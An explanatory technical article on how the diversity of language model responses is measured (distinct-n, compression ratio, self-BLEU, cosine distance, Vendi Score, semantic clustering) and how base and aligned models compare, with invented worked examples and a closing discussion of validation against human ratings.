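# Measuring the diversity of language model responses, and comparing base with aligned models

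## Base models, aligned models and what diversity of responses means

The diversity of a language model's responses is how much its answers to one prompt, or to a range of prompts, differ from one another. Answers to the same prompt can differ because the model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and software normally picks each piece at random according to those probabilities. Researchers measure diversity to compare models, most often a *base model*, which developers have trained only to predict text, with an *aligned model*, which developers have trained further to give helpful answers that people prefer. Many studies report that aligned models score lower on diversity, but the significance of that result depends on what the scores measure.

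### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the model's probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A base model therefore continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an aligned model answers that the capital is Paris.

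Developers close that gap with several training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue next-token training on prompts with example answers, so the model learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

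A modern recipe often applies these methods in sequence. For Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, Lambert gives about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs for the next stage and about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. "Alignment" can mean any or all of these stages, so a claim about its effect on diversity is incomplete unless the stage is specified.

The mathematics of the preference stage gives a reason to expect some narrowing. RLHF and DPO both aim at high reward while penalising movement away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The ideal solution is

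$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used, the better one becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. A reward gap of 0.5 makes the ratio about 22,000. Two responses with equal reward keep their old odds, however, so in theory this stage removes variety only where the reward differs. The formula leaves open whether the losers are useless answers or merely unusual ones, and real training only approximates it.

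A base model has only learned to predict tokens, but some of those tokens can come from text that looks like an assistant's answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who describe their family of open models in *Olmo 3*, trained the base model in three stages and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the second.

### Drawing a response: temperature and top-p

To produce a response, the software picks one token, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The person running the model can reshape the probabilities before each draw. Temperature, written $T$, divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ before the software converts them into probabilities:

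$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first row below gives the paper's probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, and the other rows apply the same formula at other temperatures. The last column is the chance that two independent draws pick the same token.

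| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

Nothing about the model changes between the rows, yet its output becomes much more varied.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, excludes the least probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it because sampling from the full distribution produces incoherent text, which the paper's experiments traced to an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens. As formulated in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), the method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.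 With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the example above keeps tokens A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. At a temperature of 0.5 it keeps only A and B, so lowering the temperature can also make top-p sampling exclude more tokens.

Studies use different sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used 0.5 and added a penalty on repeated tokens. Diversity scores from the two studies would not be directly comparable even with the same models and prompts.

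### The same prompt many times, or many prompts once

A *response set* is the collection of $K$ responses sampled from one model for one prompt. Kirk and colleagues write it as $O^i_\pi$ for model $\pi$ and prompt $x_i$, and they drew $K = 16$ responses for each of $N = 500$ prompts. Let $D$ be any metric that takes a set of texts and returns a number for how varied they are. *Per-input diversity* is the average score of the response sets:

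$$\text{PerInputDiversity}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(O^i_\pi\right)$$

*Across-input diversity* takes only the first response to each prompt, $O^i_\pi[1]$, pools these and scores the pool once:

$$\text{CrossInputDiversity}_D(\pi) = D\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} O^i_\pi[1]\right)$$

The first number is an average over 500 sets, each containing 16 responses to the same question. The second is a single score for 500 responses to different questions.

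A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but answers every question differently, has no per-input diversity and a great deal of across-input diversity. If a model ignored its prompt, changing the question would add no variety beyond what resampling already gives. Kirk and colleagues included the across-input measure partly to look for a milder version of this fault, in which a model falls into one style whatever the question.

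### Form, content and the room inside one response

Two responses can differ in *form* (wording and structure) or in *content* (ideas, stances or answers), and a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in the other. "Coffee after lunch ruins sleep" and "Coffee after lunch never ruins sleep" share nearly all their words but contradict each other, while a numbered list and a paragraph can give identical advice. *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the slides for a conference talk by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, uses one metric for form, one for topic or content, and one for logical diversity, which detects contradictions.

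Variety can also appear either across samples, where a user has to ask again to see it, or within a single long response that covers several possibilities. Lake and colleagues call the first *distributional pluralism* and the second *Overton pluralism*. An invented set of answers to "How can I sleep better?" illustrates all four notions.

| Sample | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop drinking coffee after lunch. | Wake at a fixed time, skip caffeine after lunch and keep the bedroom dark. If the trouble lasts, see a doctor. |
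| 2 | No caffeine in the afternoon, that fixed it for me. | Avoid afternoon caffeine, get up at the same hour daily and darken your room. See a doctor if it continues. |
| 3 | Ask your doctor about sleep apnoea. | (1) Same wake-up time. (2) No caffeine after lunch. (3) Dark room. (4) A doctor, if poor sleep persists. |
| 4 | How can I fall asleep faster? How can I stop snoring? | For better sleep: a regular wake-up time, no late caffeine, a dark room, and medical advice if nothing helps. |
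| 5 | Get up at the same time every day, even Sundays. | Try a dark bedroom, a steady wake-up time and no caffeine after lunch. A doctor can help if this fails. |

Each column's five answers form ten pairs. In the base column, nine of the ten pairs differ in content. The exception is the first two answers, which differ only in form. In the aligned column, no pairs differ in content, although the third answer has a different layout. By any comparison between samples, the base model's answers are much more diverse.

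Counting ideas reverses the order. The five base responses contain three pieces of advice in total (caffeine, a doctor, a fixed wake-up time), while each aligned response contains four. One aligned answer therefore gives a reader more advice than all five base answers together, but a metric that only compares samples with one another cannot measure this. The fourth base response contains no advice for someone who wants to sleep, yet it still raises the base model's score.

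If both models are then asked a second question, such as "How can I save money?", the aligned model may return another four-part answer with the same structure. Its content would then differ entirely across inputs, but its form would hardly change.

### Why anyone wants varied answers

For many questions, such as arithmetic problems, users want the correct answer every time, not a variety of answers. Diversity matters for particular uses. Kirk and colleagues name story generation, scientific research and red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. If a tester's attack generator produces sixteen phrasings of the same attack, other kinds of attack remain untested.

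Repeated sampling on hard problems also depends on variation. A developer draws many attempts and keeps the most common answer, or uses a scoring model to choose one, but this doesn't help if every attempt makes the same mistake. Training needs variation too. Lambert explains that in RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem it solves every time or never, because all its attempts earn the same reward. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts.

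Lack of diversity is also a concern with synthetic data, meaning training text generated by an AI system. The SFT examples for Tülu 3 came largely from other models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A model learns less from a million examples if many of them are near-duplicates.

Some social scientists would like to use models as simulated survey respondents, which is more demanding because the spread of answers has to match the spread in a population. If 90 per cent of people choose one of four options, a model that picks each option a quarter of the time gives very diverse answers but represents the population badly. Lake and colleagues treat subjective questions about identity as involving a different notion of diversity from the one they study, and a result about advice or summaries does not automatically apply to such questions.

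### The common claim, and the evidence available to test it

The usual claim is that alignment improves the quality of a model's responses but reduces their diversity. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with Llama-3-8B in which the base version scored 3.15 times as high as the aligned version on diversity, and the aligned version scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The experiment measured diversity as the number of groups of equivalent responses, and quality as the average score from another model.

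*The Alignment Tax* (2026) makes the stronger claim that alignment *causes* the loss. It sampled ten responses to each of 200 questions from both the base and the aligned version of Qwen3-14B, at a temperature of 1, and grouped responses that shared enough two-word sequences. The base model's responses formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the aligned model's formed 3.58. All ten responses fell into one group for 28.5 per cent of the questions with the aligned model and 1 per cent with the base model.

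A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but its meaning is less certain. The two models were given the same questions and run at the same temperature and numerical precision, but their answers could still differ in length and layout. Grouping by shared word pairs also counts two phrasings of one fact as two groups if they share too few pairs, so the 9.26 reflects differences in form as well as content. Kirk and colleagues, who also found lower diversity after RLHF than after SFT, warn that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs and that most diversity metrics are sensitive to length.

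Other researchers dispute the interpretation. Lake and colleagues attribute most of the apparent drop to aligned models leaving out poor answers and merging several answers into one. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) argues that base models already have a latent tendency to converge, which instruction tuning reveals and amplifies. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings and concludes that the effect depends on the aspect of diversity and the evaluation protocol. One study in that review compared outputs for different inputs and found that instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity but lower semantic diversity than their base models. The dispute is therefore about the validity of the metrics as well as the models.

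Testing any of this requires both the base and aligned versions of a model. Developers of closed models rarely release the base version, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight families, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Even these families sometimes lack a released base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B.

The most useful model families publish a checkpoint after every training stage, so researchers can tie a change to SFT, DPO or RLVR instead of to "alignment" as a whole. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such families, including OLMo 2 at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 at 7 billion and Tülu 3 at 8 billion. These models are small and have comparatively simple training histories. Lambert says that leading commercial models go through many rounds of post-training and that their developers have not released the full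 details. Lake and colleagues, who tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, caution that the largest models may behave differently.

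## How the metrics turn a set of responses into a number

Per-input and across-input diversity both depend on the choice of the metric $D$. Researchers have proposed dozens. Lexical metrics are computed from the words themselves. Embedding metrics first use a model to convert each text into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and then measure how spread out the vectors are. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 embedding metrics.

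Four invented answers to the question "Why did the picnic end early?" show how the main metrics work and where they disagree.

| Label | Response |
|---|---|
| A | The dog bit Tom. |
| B | Tom bit the dog. |
| C | It started raining heavily. |
| D | A downpour suddenly began. |

A and B contain the same words but describe different events. C and D have no words in common but describe the same event. Most readers would therefore count three explanations in the set.

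### Counting repeated words and sequences

The most familiar lexical metric is distinct-n. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If a response set contains $C$ n-grams in total, of which $N$ are different, then

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{N}{C}$$

The four picnic answers have four words each, so each contains three two-word sequences, for a total of twelve. Only "the dog" occurs twice if capitalization is ignored, so distinct-2 is 11/12, or 0.92. Distinct-1 is lower, at 12/16, or 0.75, because A and B use the same four words in a different order.

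Small differences in procedure change these values. Some software joins the responses into one string before counting, which creates extra sequences where one response ends and the next begins. Here that would add "tom tom", "dog it" and "heavily a", and raise distinct-2 to 14/15. Methods of combining the scores for different $n$ also vary. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) averages the scores for $n = 1$ to 5, so its result cannot exceed 1. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds the scores for $n = 1$ to 4, so its "n-gram diversity" can reach 4.

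Distinct-n falls as text accumulates, because common words keep returning while new words become rarer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) to correct for this. They keep $N$ but divide it by the number of different tokens that $C$ random draws would produce. Suppose that all $V$ tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely. One draw misses a given token with probability $(V-1)/V$, and all $C$ draws miss it with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$. Adding up the chances that each token appears at least once gives the expected count, and so

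$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

For the picnic answers, $N = 12$ and $C = 16$. With $V = 30{,}522$, the vocabulary size that Liu and colleagues used, the expected count is 15.996 and EAD is 0.75, the same as distinct-1. For 16 responses of 200 tokens each, $C = 3{,}200$ and the expected count is about 3,038. Even then, EAD is only about 5 per cent higher than distinct-1, because random draws from such a large vocabulary seldom repeat.

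Words in real text are not drawn uniformly, since "the" is far more common than "downpour". Liu and colleagues therefore treated the uniform case as an upper bound and hypothesized that the expected count for real text is roughly proportional to it. Whether this approximation is good enough depends on how response lengths vary.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3. It computes EAD for sequences of $n = 1$ to 5 tokens and averages the results. It keeps $V$ at the size of the token vocabulary, although there are vastly more possible five-token sequences than tokens, so the ratio can exceed 1. For example, 3,200 five-token sequences that all differ would score 3,200/3,038, or 1.05, with the vocabulary above. The paper caps the score at 1.

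A compression program offers another way to count repetition. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* joins all the outputs into one file and computes

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A higher ratio means less diversity. The paper's prose inverts the fraction, but its equation and scores use this form. The metric needs a reasonable amount of text, since gzip's fixed overhead would dominate the result for four short sentences. Gzip also searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats, so in a very large pool it misses identical responses that are further apart than that.

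The same paper also replaces each word with one of 36 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb", and compresses the sequence of tags. Two answers with different words but the same sentence pattern then count as repetitive.

### Comparing responses in pairs

Any score for how similar two texts are can become a diversity metric. Tevet and Berant set out the general recipe, which is to average the similarity over all pairs in the response set and reverse the sign. Many authors instead subtract the average from one, which ranks response sets in the same order:

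$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the responses, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

Jaccard similarity is a simple choice. It divides the number of words that two responses share by the number of words that occur in either:

$$J(y_i, y_j) = \frac{|W_i \cap W_j|}{|W_i \cup W_j|}$$

where $W_i$ is the set of different words in response $i$. A and B have identical word sets, so their similarity is 1 and their distance is 0. The other five pairs share nothing and have a distance of 1. The average distance is 5/6, or 0.83. The same formula works for things other than words. Karouzos and colleagues apply it to fragments of the syntax trees of computer programs, to find out whether correct solutions differ in structure.

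Self-BLEU takes word order into account. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how closely a translation matches a reference. BLEU calculates what share of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and penalizes translations shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's responses in the same way, using its other responses as references. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) compares each text with all the others at once and reports one minus the average score, so higher values mean more diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares texts two at a time and reports the average score, so higher values mean less diversity.

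With B as the reference, all four of A's words match, but only one of its three two-word sequences does, and none of the longer ones. Self-BLEU takes the geometric mean of these match rates, which is zero if any of them is zero. The picnic set therefore gets a self-BLEU of 0, the most diverse value possible, unless the software applies smoothing. Jaccard distance is also a lexical metric, but it gives A and B the least diverse value possible.

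### Which lexical scores are redundant

Lexical metrics can overlap in what they measure, so a paper that reports a decline in five of them may have only one or two independent pieces of evidence. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* examined this overlap using summaries that six instruction-tuned models wrote of news articles, 500 each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. It computed all the scores for each model's summaries, then correlated the scores with one another.

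Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other scores that count words and sequences, including n-gram diversity and the moving-average type-token ratio, which is the proportion of different words within a sliding window. It can therefore stand in for all of them. It correlated weakly with self-BLEU.

Self-repetition also added information. This score takes every four-word sequence in a text, counts how many other texts contain it, adds up those counts and takes a logarithm:

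$$\text{SRS}(d) = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i} N_i\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of other texts that contain the $i$-th sequence of text $d$. The final score is the average over all texts. It had only moderate correlations with the rest.

The paper recommends reporting four scores: compression ratio, compression ratio on part-of-speech tags, self-repetition and self-BLEU. It also recommends reporting text length, because the scores aren't comparable without it. It advises against using average similarity based on BERTScore, which matches words through their embeddings. On CNN/DailyMail, that score stayed between 0.667 and 0.702 for every source, from full news articles to the shortest model summaries. Compression is also faster to compute. For about 50,000 instructions, the paper estimated that the scores that compare every pair of texts would take between 48 and 800 hours.

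These correlations come from across-input data, with one summary per article, and from only six models. Sixteen responses to one prompt share a topic and many of its words, so the scores could correlate differently there. The paper gives good reason not to count distinct-2 and compression ratio as separate evidence, but its shortlist is less certain to suit per-input diversity.

### Distances between embeddings

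Average pairwise cosine distance is the standard embedding metric. An embedding model converts response $i$ into a vector $e_i$, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as their similarity:

$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the response vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 1 means the responses have little in common. The cosine measures meaning only if the vectors represent meaning. Tevet and Berant also compute the cosine from vectors of n-gram counts, which makes it a lexical metric.

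Suppose an embedding model captures the meaning of the picnic answers fairly well. It might give A and B a similarity of 0.5, C and D 0.9, and each of the other four pairs 0.2. (These values are invented, and a real model might give A and B a much higher similarity.) The average similarity is 2.2/6, or 0.37, so the average distance is 0.63.

*Rao's quadratic entropy*, a measure from ecology, is closely related. It is the expected distance between two items drawn at random, with replacement, from a population in which item $i$ has share $p_i$:

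$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

If each response has a share of $1/K$, $Q$ equals the average pairwise distance multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. The factor accounts for drawing the same response twice, which gives a distance of zero. For the picnic set, $Q$ is 0.75 × 0.63, or about 0.48. The shares are useful when responses fall into groups of unequal size. Some researchers also adapt $Q$ to weight distances by response quality.

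Averages of this kind rise more slowly as diversity increases. With $m$ equally common answers that have nothing in common, $Q$ is $1 - 1/m$, so going from two answers to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight only raises it to 0.875. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) criticises average dissimilarity for this reason, and also for ignoring correlations between features. For example, a collection in which colour and shape vary independently is more varied than one in which every circle is red and every square is blue, but an average over pairs can give both the same score.

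### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative, the Vendi Score, is an effective number of different responses. Ecologists use a similar number for species, which they calculate as the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one of the ten accounts for nearly all the trees, the number is close to one. Responses have no species labels, so the Vendi Score derives the shares from the similarities between responses.

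Start with a $K \times K$ matrix $S$ that contains the similarity of every pair of responses, with ones on the diagonal. Divide it by $K$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$. Each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent direction in which the responses lie. For a valid similarity function the eigenvalues are never negative, and they always sum to one, so they can play the part of species' shares:

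$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two responses are at all similar, every eigenvalue is $1/K$, and the score is $K$.

The similarities for the picnic set produce eigenvalues of 0.537, 0.313, 0.125 and 0.025. Their entropy is 1.05, so the score is $e^{1.05}$, or 2.86. The table compares this score with the other metrics for the whole set and for the two awkward pairs alone.

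| Metric | A and B only | C and D only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Average Jaccard distance | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Vendi Score | 1.75 | 1.22 | 2.86 |

The lexical metrics rate the two descriptions of rain as more diverse than the two stories about a bite, and the embedding metrics reverse that order. The last column does not show this disagreement, because two metrics can agree on the total and disagree completely about which responses are redundant. For example, the Vendi formula gives 2.83 for the whole set with Jaccard similarities, almost the same as the 2.86 it gives with embeddings, but one version treats B as a copy of A and the other treats D as a near-copy of C.

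The average similarity alone goes a long way towards determining the Vendi Score. Suppose every pair among $K$ responses has the same cosine distance $d$, and so the same similarity $1 - d$. The matrix $S/K$ then has one large eigenvalue and $K-1$ small ones:

$$\lambda_1 = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,d, \qquad \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_K = \frac{d}{K}$$

With 16 responses and a distance of 0.32, the large eigenvalue is 0.70 and the other fifteen are 0.02 each. The entropy is 1.42 and the Vendi Score is about 4.2. With a distance of 0.12, the large eigenvalue is 0.8875, the others are 0.0075 each, and the score is about 1.9.

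Those two distances come from Karouzos and colleagues. Averaged over their 15 tasks, the cosine distance was 0.32 for the base version of Olmo 3 and 0.12 for the version trained for step-by-step reasoning. They report Vendi Scores of about 3.4 and 1.8, close to the calculated 4.2 and 1.9. They also point out that agreement between the two metrics is not independent confirmation, because both use the same similarity matrix. The Vendi Score mainly restates the result in units that are easier to interpret.

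The reported scores are slightly lower than the calculated ones. This is expected because, for a given average distance, the Vendi Score is highest when all pairs are equally similar, and any clustering lowers it. The picnic set scores 2.86, but it would score 3.37 if all six pairs had the average similarity of 0.37. A more extreme case is a model that gives one answer eight times and an unrelated answer eight times. Its average distance is 0.53. Evenly spread responses with that average would score 7.7, but this set scores 2, so in such cases the Vendi Score adds information that the average distance lacks.

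The phrase "effective number" also conceals a choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the metric to the whole family of Hill numbers, which ecologists use to give rare species more or less weight:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary Vendi Score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. At $q = 0$, the formula counts every eigenvalue above zero, however small, and gives an effective number of 4 for the four picnic sentences. At $q = 2$ it gives 2.48, and as $q$ grows it approaches $1/\lambda_1$, or 1.86, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue.

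Su and colleagues tested whether embedding metrics respond correctly to known changes. They built collections of 10,000 items, some from simulated points and some from Wikipedia text, and varied one property at a time: the number of groups, how evenly items were spread across them, or the distance between them. Average pairwise distance, which they describe as the most common embedding metric, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its structure, did best overall. The ranking may not hold for response sets, which have perhaps 16 items, but the result weakens the case for using average distance by default.

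### Contradictions and clusters of meaning

Cosine similarity does not distinguish well between responses that agree with each other and responses that only discuss the same claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model measures agreement more directly, by estimating the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the result over both directions, and use it as the similarity in the pairwise formula. A diversity score of 0 means that the responses all imply one another, 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

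Such models are trained on single sentences, so the paper pairs the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Two long answers that make the same points in a different order may look less consistent than they are.

Another approach sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning and counts the groups, or computes the entropy of their shares:

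$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Grouping the picnic answers by meaning puts A and B in separate groups and C and D together in a third, which gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The number of groups is 3 and the entropy is 1.04. The exponential of the entropy, 2.83, is an effective number of meanings. It equals the Vendi Score for a similarity function that returns 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The groups depend on the rule that decides when two responses belong together. A rule based on shared words would put A and B together and separate C and D, but the entropy would be the same.

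### The number of samples

Many of these scores change with $K$, even if the model and its settings stay the same. If a model always returns the same sentence, and that sentence has no repeated word pairs, four samples contain each pair four times, so distinct-2 is 1/4. With sixteen samples, it is 1/16. Compression ratio also depends on $K$, because gzip can match each additional response against more earlier text. Self-BLEU does too when it compares each response with all the others at once, because a larger pool of references contains more matches.

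The Vendi Score, by contrast, usually rises as $K$ grows, and its maximum is $K$. The table applies the equal-similarity formula to the two distances from the Olmo 3 example.

| Responses per prompt | Highest possible score | Vendi at distance 0.32 | Vendi at distance 0.12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.26 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.15 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 64 | 6.88 | 2.35 | 2.9 |

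A base model that scores 2.26 with four samples is no less diverse than one that scores 4.15 with sixteen. The ratio between the base and aligned models' scores also changes with the number of samples, so whether one is "twice as diverse" as the other depends on the number of samples as well as the models. Dividing by the number of samples, $K$, doesn't make the scores comparable, since 2.26/4 is 0.56 and 4.15/16 is 0.26.

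This growth eventually slows. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the entropy in their formula approaches a fixed value as samples accumulate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Sixteen samples are usually too few for the entropy to be close to that value.

A count of groups cannot exceed $K$ either. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, ten responses from the base model formed 9.26 groups on average. This is so close to the maximum of ten that a model that could produce fifty kinds of answer would score about the same as one that could produce five hundred.

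Average pairwise distance is the exception, because its expected value is the same for any $K$ of two or more, although small samples make it noisier. This holds only if the average is taken over pairs of different responses. Rao's quadratic entropy also includes each response's zero distance from itself, which multiplies the result by 0.75 for four responses and by 0.94 for sixteen. A sum of distances grows much faster with $K$, because four responses have 6 pairs and sixteen have 120. A metric's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it is a sum or an average. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" refers to the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and the average in another. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* prints a pairwise formula that divides the sum over all pairs by only the number of texts minus one. A score calculated this way would grow with the size of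 the collection, but the scores the paper reports are all below one.

### Embedding model, tokeniser and pooling

Embedding models differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated texts, and this shifts every score. Suppose a second model ranks the six picnic pairs in the same order as the first but compresses the scale, so that similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.6, 0.75 and 0.95. The average cosine distance falls from 0.63 to 0.32, and the Vendi Score from 2.86 to 2.07, although the responses are the same. A distance of 0.3 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and such values are comparable across studies only if the studies used the same embedding model.

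The embedding model also determines which differences between responses are measured. Su and colleagues note that some models represent style and others meaning, so the same formula would measure diversity of style with one and diversity of meaning with the other. For programs, Karouzos and colleagues add a second embedding model specialised for code, since a general one may mainly capture surface features of the text.

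Lexical scores depend on how software splits text into units. The picnic calculations ignored capital letters. If "The" and "the" count as different words, "the dog" no longer repeats and distinct-2 rises from 0.92 to 1.00. A and B then share three of five words instead of all four, so their Jaccard distance rises from 0 to 0.4. Punctuation and word fragments have similar effects. For EAD, the tokeniser determines both the counts and the vocabulary size $V$. Karouzos and colleagues take $V$ from the tokeniser of the model under test. This is convenient within one model family, but the denominators would differ between two families with different tokenisers.

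The final choice is how to combine the results for different prompts. Tevet and Berant, like Karouzos and colleagues, compute a score for each response set and then average the scores, which matches the definition of per-input diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* instead joins outputs for different inputs into one text, which suits across-input diversity. Pooling many responses to each of many prompts and computing a single score causes problems.

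Friedman and Dieng prove that if responses to different prompts have zero similarity, the Vendi Score of the whole pool equals the effective number of prompts multiplied by the geometric mean of the scores for the individual prompts. With 500 prompts and the same number of responses to each, a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt would score 500, and one with two effective responses per prompt would score 1,000. Both scores mostly reflect the variety of the prompts.

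Scoring each prompt separately and then averaging the scores avoids this, but the average can hide differences between prompts. An average Vendi Score of 5 might mean five effective responses to every prompt, or nine to half of the prompts and one to the rest.

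## Whether the scores track differences that people recognise

The picnic answers were easy to judge because any reader can count three explanations in them. For real response sets, the correct answer isn't known, so researchers need an outside standard to test a metric against. They have mostly used human ratings, response sets whose diversity was controlled in advance, or both.

### Controlling temperature, then controlling content

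Tevet and Berant choose a *diversity parameter*, a setting that controls some aspect of diversity, and produce many response sets at different values of it. They then compute the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between a metric's scores and the parameter. A $\rho$ of 1 means the metric ranks the sets in exactly the same order as the parameter, and a $\rho$ of 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

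Their decoding test uses temperature as the parameter. Language models wrote story endings, replies to Reddit comments and continuations of three-word prompts from film dialogue, in sets of ten, at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2.

In Tevet and Berant's content test, crowdworkers wrote the responses. Each worker wrote five responses to a context, making them as different in content and structure as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping the content but changing the form. The original five count as a set with high content diversity, and the five paraphrases as a set with low content diversity. Each task had 100 sets of each kind. For both tests, crowdworkers also rated the sets' diversity from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set, and Tevet and Berant scored these ratings in the same way as the automatic metrics.

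| Metric | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: prompts | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine of n-gram counts | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
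| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

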